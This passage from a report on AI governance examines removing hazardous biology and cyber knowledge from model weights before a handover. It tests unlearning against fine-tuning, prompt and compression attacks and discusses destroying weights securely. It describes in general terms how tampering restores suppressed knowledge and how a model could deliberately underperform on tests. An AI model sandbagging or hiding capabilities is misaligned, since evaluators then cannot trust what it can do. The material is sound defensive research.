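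But excision left much of the knowledge in the model. On its own, it reduced Qwen3.5's biology score only from 83.2% to 62.9%. The final cleanup used RMU, a method that mostly suppresses knowledge, and it lowered the score to 32.4%, which was more than half of the total drop. Jin and colleagues explain that the old experts don't forget everything and that some of the knowledge is in parts of the network that the second stage never changes.

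REX also removed more legitimate knowledge than RMU did. Qwen3.5's overall MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2% with REX but stayed at 82.4% with RMU alone. Most of the loss was in biology and health, where the score fell 20 points, from 86.9% to 66.9%, a drop that a hospital that bought the model would notice.

Like GRAM's modules, the removed experts work again once someone puts them back. When Jin and colleagues restored them to the cleaned model, its biology score rose from 32.4% to 80.8% without further training. The experts therefore belong on the inventory alongside the parent model.

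### How much knowledge returned

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, with the life-science material removed. The RMU version of Qwen3.5 rose from 44.1% to 78.3% on WMDP biology, almost back to the original model's 83.2%. The REX version rose from 32.4% to 42.8%.

The two versions started from different scores, so it is fairer to compare the restored fraction, which is the share of the lost score that came back:

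restored fraction = (score after fine-tuning − score before) ÷ (original score − score before)

The ratio is 34.2 ÷ 39.1, or about 87%, for RMU and 10.4 ÷ 50.8, or about 20%, for REX. The RMU model is very unlikely to have learned dangerous biology from data with no life science in it, so most of that knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

However, the 20% comes from a procedure that requires the hazardous experts, which a successor wouldn't have. Jin and colleagues put these experts back into the REX model before fine-tuning it and cut them out again afterwards. During fine-tuning, the router kept sending biology-related text to those experts, so much of what the model relearned ended up in them and was removed with them. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model without the experts, as a successor would have to, its score rose to 63.0%, a restored fraction of about 60%.

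The same calculation for all three models in the study gives these restored fractions for biology:

| Model | RMU | REX, experts present during fine-tuning | REX, experts already removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 87% | 20% | 60% |
| Intern-S2 | 97% | 47% | 65% |
| Gemma 4 | 64% | 17% | 49% |

REX still outperforms RMU in every row, but a successor that fine-tuned the reduced model for harmless reasons would recover half to two-thirds of the lost score. A holder that wants to improve the model before selling it should do so while the experts are still attached.

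None of these tests involved a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge. A hostile successor would fine-tune on virology papers and probably recover more of it with less training. Jin and colleagues also had no reference model that had never been trained on the subject, so they could not measure how close REX comes to removal in the strict sense.

Less was restored in cybersecurity, where the fractions were between 26% and 29% with the experts already removed. A low WMDP score is weak evidence that a model can't hack, so this result is only weakly encouraging for the field where removal is hardest.

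### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make the fine-tuning itself fail. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) aimed to make a released model no more useful to an attacker for a harmful task than starting from scratch, which is close to the standard for removal. The model's weights are left in a state from which the harmful task is hard to learn.

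The developer can train a model to resist harmful fine-tuning by simulating the attack. In each round, a simulated attacker fine-tunes the current model on the harmful task for a few steps. The training algorithm measures how well the attack worked, then adjusts the weights from before the attack to make the same attack less effective. It also trains the model on a useful task, because otherwise the easiest defence would be to ruin the model altogether.

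Henderson and colleagues tested this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies with all pronouns made neutral. They wanted the model to identify a person's profession but not their gender. After 50,000 rounds, attackers who fine-tuned the model to identify gender did about as well as if they had started from random weights. Rehearsed attacks of only 16 steps were enough for the model to resist attackers who trained for up to 1,000 steps. A simpler defence without rehearsed attacks had no apparent effect.

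The result was promising, but sorting biographies into two groups is much simpler than designing a virus. The method also needs examples of the harmful task, so a developer can block only the uses it has thought of.

TAR, a method from 2024, applied the same approach to much larger language models. It simulates attacks of several steps and trains the model to keep refusing afterwards, or to keep its predictions close to random (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, *A Few Steps Further*, 2026). The same paper reports that when other researchers retested TAR and a second defence, RepNoise, changes as small as a different random seed or different fine-tuning data overturned the original conclusions.

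This seems to be typical. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found that researchers who propose a defence often report that it resists thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When outsiders attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps, and ordinary unlearning lasts only dozens. The comparison is a little unfair, because one step usually processes several examples, so a few hundred steps might use several thousand. But the retests of TAR show that the difference in units doesn't fully explain the gap. Casper and colleagues add that the defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

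*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Five were versions of Llama 3 with added defences, including one with TAR. The researchers searched for the tampering settings that did the most harm, but ignored any that lowered the model's score on a general test by more than a tenth. Without that limit, some tampered models would agree to anything but might be too damaged to help anyone. The researchers graded answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. All 21 models, with or without added defences, scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering.

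The models tested in TamperBench mostly had the hazardous knowledge and had been refusing to use it, so the paper is better evidence about refusals than about removal. But it shows that a holder can't rely on refusals after a handover, even if it has trained the model to resist tampering.

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker fine-tunes a defended model for longer than usual. They applied six defences to four models and fine-tuned each combination at three speeds. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. On one model, the six defended versions finished almost exactly as harmful as the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by making the model less capable.

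They attribute the general failure to the order of events. Before releasing the weights, the defender has to choose how many steps of fine-tuning to train the model to resist. The attacker can then see the result and train for longer. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. This kind of defence may therefore delay a successor that fine-tunes briefly or has no interest in the capability, but it is a poor defence against a government that wants the capability back and has its own computers.

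### Choosing a method before a transfer

A holder with only a few engineers left could still apply RMU, which needs little more than a forget set, some ordinary text and a short training run. That may be enough if the successor will only use the model through servers that somebody else controls. If the successor also receives the weights, the first round of routine fine-tuning could undo most of the unlearning without anybody noticing.

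REX is a better choice for biology in a mixture-of-experts model, provided the buyer can accept a model that is worse at medicine. It also takes more skill, because Jin and colleagues used different settings for each model and subject, and a team new to the method would need time to find its own. UNDO suits a developer with plenty of computing power that was planning a smaller model anyway. In principle, such a developer could use REX first and then distil the result, which might remove some of what REX leaves behind, but neither team tried this.

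The version of Qwen3.5 in these tests has 35 billion parameters and is not a leading commercial system. A company that tries REX or UNDO on its best model would be running the first experiment of its kind, perhaps a few weeks before the closing date. If the results are poor, it can still withhold the weights.

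## Testing whether the removal holds before the handover

Before a holder releases a reduced model, testers should attack it in the ways a successor might. An acceptance test can begin with the easiest check and stop at the first failure. The testers question the model with its safeguards off, fine-tune it on unrelated data, fine-tune it on hazardous data and compress its weights. If the model passes these checks, they compare it with a reference model that never learned the subject. Few developers test this thoroughly. Casper and colleagues found no tampering tests in the technical reports for most leading open-weight models, and little infrastructure for running such tests.

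Every successful attack produces another model with the hazardous capability. The testers therefore need the same security measures that protect the parent model, and they should add each retrained copy to the inventory.

### Questions with the safeguards off

The testers start by repeating the baseline test on the reduced model. Suppose they use the biology section of WMDP, which has 1,273 questions with four options each. A model that guesses will get 25% right on average, but luck will move its score up or down. The standard deviation is:

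√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 1,273) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

About 95% of models guessing at random would score within 1.96 standard deviations of the 25% average, or between 22.6% and 27.4%. The version of Qwen3.5 that Jin and colleagues produced with REX scored 32.4%, so it was almost certainly doing better than random guessing. It may have used some knowledge of biology or clues in the answer options, and only comparison with a reference model could show which. A score far below 22.6% would also be suspicious, because a model usually needs some information about the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

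A score at chance doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, even if the testers ask about every fact. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained nine small models on invented facts and then tried to remove those facts. When tested with the phrasings from training, some of the models looked very close to one retrained without the facts, but many of these still answered correctly when the questions were reworded. Testers should therefore write new questions after the removal is finished and keep them from the engineers who did it.

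Rewording the test questions isn't enough either. Yang and Yeung also took models that still knew the facts and simply lowered the probability of the answers they were supposed to have forgotten, just before output. In 12 of 45 cases, the altered models passed every test that ran the model without retraining it.

Testers can also look inside the model. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of unlearned models. The classifiers could still identify the texts the models were supposed to have forgotten, although the usual output tests suggested success. If classifiers find such traces, testers have good reason to stop and investigate. Finding no traces is less informative, because classifiers of this kind do badly on RMU models even though clever prompts can still extract the knowledge,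 as Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

### Fine-tuning on unrelated data

Most successors will fine-tune the model on ordinary business data, so the testers do the same next, after searching the data for anything related to the hazardous subject and removing it. If the hazardous score then rises, the model can't have learned the answers from the new data, and the holder has only suppressed the capability. Jin and colleagues used this test to find that RMU had left most of Qwen3.5's biology knowledge in place.

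The testers should train the model on at least as much data as a commercial buyer would. A removal that holds after training on a thousand examples of office correspondence may not hold after the 250 million tokens that Jin and colleagues used. If it does, the capability is unlikely to return by accident, but somebody might still be able to restore it deliberately.

### Fine-tuning on related data

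The testers next act as a hostile successor might and train the model on the hazardous subject itself. Che, Casper and colleagues did this in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), using 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that they had trained to unlearn hazardous biology with eight methods. They tried 11 attacks on each version, five that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's activations or weights. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, far too little to teach a model the subject from scratch.

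The table gives scores on the biology section of WMDP for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight methods. The last column gives scores on a test of how well the model holds a conversation.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
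| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting appears very effective until someone tampers with the weights. A single training step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR held up best, but it damaged the model badly enough to impair its fluency, which would put off buyers.

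Fine-tuning also gives a fairly cautious estimate of what prompts could extract. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and on 60 of them when the UK AI Security Institute used its own attacks, which most of the team had never seen. A holder with little time should therefore try fine-tuning before hiring people to invent prompts. All these results come from versions of one fairly small model, though, and larger models may behave differently.

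A more recent test found a similar weakness in preference-based unlearning. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), NPO cut Zephyr-7B's biology score to 26%, but fine-tuning on 60 samples from the forget set raised it to 63%. With the paper's defence added, the score after the same attack was 36%. That is encouraging, but as with TAR, outsiders need to repeat the test before a holder relies on the defence.

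An attack may fail only because it was weak. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares several versions of the same attack on unlearned models. With one common training algorithm, the attack restored nothing in any model, and with another it wrecked them all. Neither result shows how well the unlearning would hold. The attack also worked best when the attacker's data mixed forgotten and ordinary examples, while paraphrases of the forgotten examples recovered much less.

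The holder can check that an attack is strong enough by first trying it on a decoy, a copy of the parent model with its hazardous knowledge suppressed by RMU. If the attack can't restore the decoy's knowledge, the testers should strengthen it before using it to judge the reduced model.

### The held-out-fact test

When a model's score rises after training on hazardous text, the model may have recovered old knowledge or learned the subject afresh. Deeb and Roger designed a test that separates the two:

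1. The testers collect facts that the parent model knew and the reduced model should have lost. The facts must be independent, so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others. Two of Deeb and Roger's examples are that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980.
2. They divide the facts at random into a training group and a held-out group.
3. They fine-tune the reduced model on the training group.
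4. They question it about the held-out group.

If fine-tuning a model on the date of a coronation makes it better at giving the date of an arcade game, the second date must have been in the weights already, because it can't be learned from the first.

Deeb and Roger tried this on Llama 3 8B after gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They used historical dates, general exam questions and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions, leaving 785. Each held-out group had 157 questions, and the model retrained on the other 628. They ran every test twice with different held-out groups, so luck could move a score by up to 5.5 points. They then calculated:

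recovery rate = held-out score of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ held-out score of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as unlearning lowered the model's general score by no more than 5%. This slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because the ratio counts correct guesses as knowledge. If the original model scored 60%, for example, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of about 53%. A model without any of the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 42%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores puts the share of knowledge that survived at 79%.

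The result was different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, taught them to the model by fine-tuning, then made it unlearn them. Recovery was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers, but stayed high after RMU. An earlier draft had reported that these facts came back too, but some of the invented names appeared twice with different birthdays, and fixing this reversed the finding. Planting harmless facts in a finished model and removing them again is therefore a poor way for a holder to test its method, because such facts may be much easier to remove than anything learned in pretraining.

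The test is fairly robust to a model that underperforms on purpose. A model might have learned to give wrong answers about pathogens while still knowing the right ones, and an ordinary exam can't distinguish this from ignorance. But during retraining, the algorithm corrects every wrong answer to the training questions, so the model can't keep underperforming on them. Since the testers picked the held-out questions at random from the same pool, the model has no obvious way to treat them differently, and the habit of answering correctly carries over.

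Deeb and Roger checked this with a model that they knew still contained the suppressed information. They stored invented birthdays in the first half of the network, then suppressed some of them by changing only the second half. The model's score fell to 35% on the suppressed birthdays but was still 82% on those it was supposed to keep. After they retrained it on some of the suppressed birthdays, it scored 83% on the rest.

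The fine-tuning test could miss facts hidden separately in different parts of the network, because uncovering one wouldn't uncover the others. A dishonest holder might also lock the knowledge behind a password and try to make the model resist fine-tuning. This wouldn't be easy, since no current method resists fine-tuning well enough, but the possibility is a reason to combine the test with others.

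A more serious limit is that the test needs facts that are independent of each other. Biology has many of these, such as which protein a particular virus uses to enter a cell. But hacking is largely a skill, and practice on one piece of code makes a model better at reading the next. Deeb and Roger removed WMDP's skill questions for this reason, and they say it would be hard to build such a test for coding. For cyber capabilities, the holder has to rely on practical tests in simulated networks and on comparison with a reference model.

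### Compressing the weights

Successors often compress a model to run it on cheaper computers. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, and pruning sets the least important weights to zero. Neither process adds knowledge, so any hazardous knowledge that appears afterwards was already in the model.

Che and colleagues cite research showing that quantisation, which rounds a model's weights, can undermine unlearning. This is probably because unlearning changes many weights only slightly, so rounding can give a weight in the unlearned model the same value as the matching weight in the original. In their own experiments, they tested pruning, which behaved much like fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text.

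The testers should compress the reduced model in every common format and ask the hazardous questions again. This takes little time because it requires no training. If the model's general scores fall along with its scores on the hazardous questions, compression is making it worse overall, and the testers have learned nothing about the removal.

### Comparing the model with one that never learned the subject

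Removal is defined by comparison with a model that never had the capability, so testers need to put such a reference model through the same attacks. Deeb and Roger criticize earlier work for counting the training steps needed to recover a capability without making this comparison. If a capability returns after 500 steps, testers can't tell without a baseline whether the knowledge was hidden or gone.

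To compare costs across models, the testers can use a standard approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Glarou and Jaggi trained their largest DETER model, which has 1.03 billion parameters, against medical text as well as filtering most of it out. The model then needed 2.09 million tokens to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections, so relearning took 6 × 1.03 billion × 2.09 million, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations. Pretraining used about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, so relearning took about 0.01% of the original computation. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish relearning in about half a minute.

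That is about twenty times the cost after filtering alone, but restoring the capability is still very cheap. A holder should report the absolute cost as well as the ratio, because a successor pays the absolute cost.

The half-minute is the training time needed to match an unfiltered model's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, on a particular collection of medical papers. Matching that loss doesn't show that the model can answer medical questions as well as the unfiltered one, let alone that it could help a doctor or an attacker. The figure also leaves out the work of collecting the papers and finding the best training settings. Glarou and Jaggi tried several settings for each model and counted only the tokens used by the fastest.

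Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found a deeper problem with measuring how much retraining it takes to restore a capability. An engineer can change that amount without changing the model's answers. A language model's attention layers multiply two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, to calculate how relevant words are to each other. If an engineer doubles the weights that produce the queries and halves those that produce the keys, every product stays the same, and so does every answer. But the training algorithm then adjusts the two sets of weights at different rates, which can make the model faster or slower to retrain.

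In one test of rescaling, researchers trained the 6.9-billion-parameter models from *Deep Ignorance* for 293 steps each on WMDP biology questions. The unfiltered model reached 68.9% on those questions. The filtered model reached 58.5% without rescaling and 69.3% with it. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction slowed its training, and it took 225 steps to reach 60% instead of 125. The filtered model needed 150 steps without rescaling.

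Rosati and colleagues go too far in concluding that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the weights were written. They used plain gradient descent for a few hundred steps, whereas the original attack ran for about 10,000, and they ran each setting only three times. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model scored 54%, below the unfiltered model's 60%, though a gap that small could be noise. Their result still matters for an acceptance test, because a dishonest holder could make a model that knows hazardous biology look slower to retrain than a filtered one just by multiplying some of the weights by a constant.

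They also show mathematically that removing information needn't make relearning slow. Suppose an engineer resets a model's final layer so that the model gives the same output to every question. The output then contains no information about the right answers, but the earlier layers still compute everything the final layer used to rely on. In the simplest case, one training step restores the answers. Testing what a model reveals therefore can't replace testing how fast it relearns.

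### Audits can refute a guarantee but not establish one

Some unlearning methods come with a mathematical guarantee that limits how well anyone can distinguish the unlearned model from one retrained without the data. A number called ε (epsilon) sets that limit. The two models are indistinguishable when ε is zero, and the guarantee weakens as ε grows until it provides almost no assurance.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) presents an auditor that tests such claims. A model is trained and unlearned many times, with random choices of which data batches to include and then forget. The auditor examines each finished model and guesses which batches were chosen. If it guesses right too often, ε must be above a certain minimum. That minimum often exceeded 50 for common methods without a guarantee, including gradient ascent, which is too high for any guarantee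 to be meaningful. It was very small for methods with a mathematical proof.

The small values are consistent with the proofs but don't confirm them, because a better auditor might guess more accurately and raise the minimum. The procedure also needs many complete training runs. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used small image and text models, and nobody could afford that many runs with a leading commercial model. The procedure tests whether traces of particular training examples remain, which isn't quite the same as testing whether a model can help with a weapon.

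Fixed pass marks worked poorly as a substitute for a reference model when Yang and Yeung tried them. Only one of the 45 reference models passed the test. In 41 cases, even the original model, which had never unlearned anything, failed the part that checked whether a model still knew the facts it was supposed to keep. When the researchers based the pass marks on the reference model's results instead, they could certify a candidate in 15 cases and had to leave the other 30 undecided.

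Retraining a reference model on the same data gave noticeably different results each time, so a holder needs at least two references to judge how large a difference is meaningful. The comparison also fails for facts that a model can infer from the information it is allowed to keep. For leading models, these facts may include some hazardous biology.

Even if the holder retrains a model from scratch on clean data, an outsider sees only the finished model and has to take the holder's word for what went into it. Showing that the model behaves like a retrained one doesn't help much, because, as *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) notes, similar behaviour can't establish which data a model learned from. Training logs aren't proof either. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes how a developer could forge a log that leaves out the deleted data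 and still passes verification.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, point out that researchers don't usually judge unlearning methods by whether the developer can offer evidence of deletion, and they try to create such evidence. They train the unlearned model until a chosen statistic clearly separates the deleted data from the rest. Their system then takes its answers from the original model and rejects any that the statistic flags. This might satisfy someone who asked a company to delete their personal data, but it would be useless in a handover, because the successor would receive the original model with a filter on its answers.

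A successor or inspector needs to know what a model can do now and how easily it could do more. They can test both on the weights without knowing everything the model was trained on. Training history matters mainly for the reference model. If the holder supplies a reference that was secretly trained on virology, it will relearn the subject quickly, and a model whose virology knowledge was poorly suppressed will look no worse by comparison.

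### A pass criterion

A reasonable criterion would require the reduced model to meet all of these conditions:

1. Its score on hazardous questions is no more than 5 points above the reference model's. This must hold with the safeguards off, after fine-tuning on unrelated data and after each kind of compression.
2. In the held-out-fact test, its score is no more than 5 points above that of the reference after the same retraining.
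3. Under the strongest attack the testers can find, bringing it up to the parent model's score takes at least half as much computation as bringing the reference up to that score.
4. The fine-tuning attacks restore most of the lost score in the decoy.
5. It fails the practical tasks that the holder listed beforehand as unacceptable, such as taking over a simulated company network.

The 5-point margin allows for chance differences between scores. If the testers rotate the held-out group until they have covered all 785 of Deeb and Roger's questions, two models that both lack the knowledge will usually score within about 4.3 points of each other. The cost threshold is looser because Rosati and colleagues slowed a model by a factor of 1.8 just by rescaling its weights, so a stricter ratio might mostly measure how the weights are scaled. For the same reason, the testers should include rescaled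 copies in their attacks.

The practical tasks can reveal a danger that the other conditions can miss. If hacking ability comes mostly from general coding skill, the reference will have it too, so a dangerous model could match the reference perfectly.

The criterion gives sensible results for the methods tested so far. RMU fails the first condition because Qwen3.5's biology score rose to 78.3% after unrelated fine-tuning. REX also fails it, with a score of 63.0%. SGTM, which confines a subject to weights that engineers can delete, would probably meet the condition on retraining effort, because its model took about as many steps to retrain as models trained on filtered data. But Shilov and colleagues used a very small model and didn't run a held-out-fact test. For now, only methods that begin before pretraining seem to have a realistic chance of passing.

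A pass would only mean that the testers failed to restore the capability with the budget they had. A successor may have more money and several years to try. The holder should therefore publish how much computation the attacks used along with the result, so that others can judge how hard the testers tried.

The holder must also avoid testing its model against a reference model that was itself trained on hazardous material. An inspector could watch the reference model's training, or use a public model trained on filtered data, such as those from *Deep Ignorance*. A public model would be easier to trust but harder to compare with the holder's, because the two would differ in size and design as well as training data.

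The hardest requirement is having a suitable reference model, one trained without the hazardous data. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that an outside verifier generally has no such model, and that the stronger forms of proof work best when developers plan for them from the start. Training a second leading model only for comparison would cost as much as training the first. A holder could instead test its removal method on small models by training one with the hazardous material and one without, applying the method to the first, and comparing the two. This would expose a bad method cheaply, but a good result might not carry over to the full-sized model. DETER's advantage grew with model size, but another method's could shrink.

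Without a full-sized reference model, a holder can still find that the removal failed if the hazardous capability returns after unrelated fine-tuning or compression, or shows up in the practical tasks. If the model passes these tests, the removal is still unverified, and in a sale the holder should probably keep the weights and offer access through its own servers.

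## Destroying model weights and their copies

Even a removal that passes every test protects very little if the successor can find the parent model. Recovering the capability is only as hard as relearning it or finding a surviving copy, whichever is easier. Before the successor takes over, the holder has to destroy the parent and everything else on its inventory that would restore the capability, or put them out of the successor's reach.

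### How small a model is

Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, but a trillion parameters is a reasonable round number for a large one. If the holder stores each parameter in 8 bits, which is one byte, the calculation is short:

1 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte

At 8 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. At 16 bits it would take up two terabytes, and at 4 bits half a terabyte. An office connection running at one gigabit per second could upload the 8-bit version in a little over two hours. The pieces that restore a capability can be much smaller. One of the removable modules that Roland and colleagues built had 49 million parameters, so at 8 bits it would take up 49 megabytes, about the size of a short phone video.

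A company that serves a model to the public has many copies of the weights, because it loads them onto every group of servers that answers requests and also keeps backups. Suppose there are 500 copies, each attempt to erase one succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the failures are independent. The chance of erasing every copy is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance that at least one survives.

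### Overwriting and physical destruction

Deleting a file in the ordinary way usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is. The contents stay on the drive until the computer overwrites them.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised the current American guidance on erasing data securely, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), in September 2025. According to NIST (2025), the final version leaves most technical details to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, to National Security Agency specifications or to a standard approved by the organisation erasing the data. The July draft explains the reasoning at more length. It divides the methods into clearing, purging and destroying, depending on how hard the data would be to recover and whether the drive remains usable.

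Clearing means overwriting every location that a user can reach. Some organisations used to do this up to 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against repeated passes, which add very little protection, and recommend a stronger method instead. A bigger problem is that overwriting can miss data on flash drives, because they contain spare memory that the user can't address and move data around to spread the wear. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical memory, but the user can reach only 900. The remaining 124 gigabytes could hold about an eighth of a one-terabyte model, which is probably useless by itself, or about 2,500 complete copies of a 49-megabyte module.

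Purging is meant to prevent even an advanced laboratory from recovering the data, while leaving the drive potentially reusable. Many drives have built-in commands that erase all their memory, including the parts a user can't reach, but the holder has to trust that the manufacturer implemented the command properly. Strong magnets can purge older magnetic disks, but they aren't a reliable way to purge flash memory, which isn't magnetic.

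Destroying a drive means making both it and its data unrecoverable, for example by melting the drive or burning it to ash. Shooting a hole through it isn't enough, because a laboratory may be able to read the undamaged parts. Chandramouli and Hibbard also advise against shredding or pulverising drives that hold anything but the least sensitive data. Small fragments of modern storage can hold a lot of data. A memory card measuring 15 by 11 millimetres can store a terabyte, so a piece two millimetres square would correspond to more than 20 gigabytes, although reading a broken chip would be extremely difficult.

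Physical destruction works only for drives the holder controls. If the weights are in a commercial cloud, the holder usually doesn't know which drives they are on and can't ask the provider to destroy equipment that also stores other customers' data.

### Destroying the key

The draft says that destroying the encryption key may be the only practical way to purge data from cloud storage. The holder encrypts the weights before storing them, which makes them look like random data, and keeps a short key that can decrypt them. To erase the weights, the holder destroys the key, which leaves the encrypted file in storage but unreadable.

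Destroying the encryption key takes a fraction of a second, however large the model is. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so an attacker who tried a billion billion keys per second would need around ten trillion years to try them all. Destroying the key is also the only method that makes copies encrypted with it useless wherever they are, including backups the holder has forgotten.

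Destroying the key works only if no unencrypted copy of the model survives, or if the holder can find and erase any surviving copy by other means. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against using this method on a drive that held, or may have held, sensitive data before the organisation switched encryption on, unless it had sanitised the drive first. A developer that trained its model on unencrypted storage and encrypted the files later therefore has to sanitise the original drives as well as destroy the key.

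The holder must also destroy every copy of the key. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on this method if anyone has backed up the key or deposited it with a third party, unless the organisation is very confident about how those copies were stored and managed. BitRaser, a company that sells erasure software, reports that the final guidance keeps both the encryption condition and the warning about copies of the key.

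Model weights are harder to keep encrypted than most archives because the model has to run. In an ordinary data centre, the server decrypts the weights and loads them into its chips' memory. That memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but the server may have saved a decrypted copy to a local drive to speed up the next start, or written part of its memory to a file when a program crashed. Engineers may also have downloaded copies to experiment with. Destroying the encryption key would leave all of this data readable.

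A developer that expects a transfer can prepare by encrypting every checkpoint from the first day of training and giving each model its own key. The draft describes drives that use separate keys for separate sections, so that an organisation can erase one section and keep the rest. Similarly, a holder could destroy the keys to the parent model and its hazardous modules on the day of the transfer while keeping the reduced model readable. An administrator who takes over a bankrupt company probably won't find the weights encrypted this way, and will have to track down individual drives.

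### Paperwork

The guidance calls for a certificate for each storage device an organisation sanitises. According to BitRaser, the certificate lists the serial number, the method and tool used, how the result was checked and who was responsible. These certificates would be good evidence, but only about the drives they list. Chandramouli and Hibbard say in the draft that an organisation will probably lose control of some of its information if it hasn't first identified where that information is.

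A government must also check whether it may destroy the files. US agencies may destroy federal records only through procedures set by law, and the draft strongly advises them to consult their records officers first. It is unclear whether model weights count as records, but the test results and correspondence about the removal very likely do. An outgoing administration should keep those anyway, because they would help its successor confirm what happened. For military and intelligence systems, NIST's guidance applies only if the responsible officials approve it.

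### Proofs of secure erasure

An inspector who doesn't trust the holder's certificates can ask a device to prove that it has erased its memory. A proof of secure erasure is an exchange of messages between an inspector's computer and the device, and most versions work by filling the device with meaningless data. In the simplest version:

1. The inspector disconnects the device from everything else and establishes how much writable memory it has.
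2. The inspector's computer sends enough random data to fill all of it.
3. The device sends the data back, and the inspector checks that it matches.

*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) uses a definition from earlier work by Perito and Tsudik, which requires the inspector and the device to hold identical data at some point in the exchange. That data must be as large as the device's entire writable memory, so a device that stored and returned all of it can have nothing else left.

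Cheating is nearly impossible if the conditions hold. Suppose the device secretly keeps b bits of its old contents. It then has no room for b bits of the random data, and because random data can't be compressed, it has to guess them:

chance of passing ≤ 1 ÷ 2ᵇ

If it keeps only 100 bits, the chance is less than one in 10³⁰. A 49-megabyte module has almost 400 million bits.

The simple version is slow for large machines. A server with 30 terabytes of storage on a 10-gigabit connection would need more than 13 hours to receive the data and send it back. Other protocols send less data and make the device compute what fills its memory, but some save time by greatly weakening the guarantee of erasure. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several that researchers have implemented. KK reduces the computation but erases only a small fraction of the memory, so it would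 be useless for destroying a model. DFKP erases all of the memory and has a formal security proof. Others have no such proof or don't guarantee erasure at all.

Without the disconnection in step 1, the device could send the random data to an accomplice, keep its old contents and fetch the data back when the inspector asks for it. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols that don't require complete isolation and remain secure as long as communication with the accomplice is relatively slow. An inspector in a data centre should probably still unplug the network cables, because engineers connect servers there with very fast links so that the machines can share the work of running a model.

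The inspector also needs to know how much memory the device has. A server with a hidden second drive could easily pass the test, as could a flash drive that stored old data in its spare memory. This research deals with computing devices in general, and nobody appears to have used it to retire a leading AI model. The method should also work for model weights, since they are ordinary data, but an inspector would have to test all of the thousands of devices in a data centre.

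### Why nobody can prove that no copy exists

Even if every device passes, the proof covers only the devices that the holder presented. Suppose two companies each erase 500 servers in front of an inspector, but an employee of one company copied the weights to a portable drive the week before and took it home. The servers behave identically at both companies, so the inspector cannot determine from any test on them which company's weights were copied.

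The inspector can only collect evidence that suggests there is no hidden copy. Traffic records might show whether anybody sent a terabyte out of the building. If the company had always limited outgoing traffic from its model servers to one megabyte per second, a thief would have needed more than 11 days to send that much. It also helps if very few people had access to decrypted weights and if guards controlled which drives came in and out. But all of this has to be in place long before the transfer of control. Iraq's experience after 1991 suggests that inspectors won't give much weight to records that the holder kept alone and can't corroborate.

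The holder may also have given copies of the weights to a cloud provider, a government agency or a customer that runs the model on its own premises. The holder can demand certificates of destruction from them, but it then relies on their searches as well as its own.

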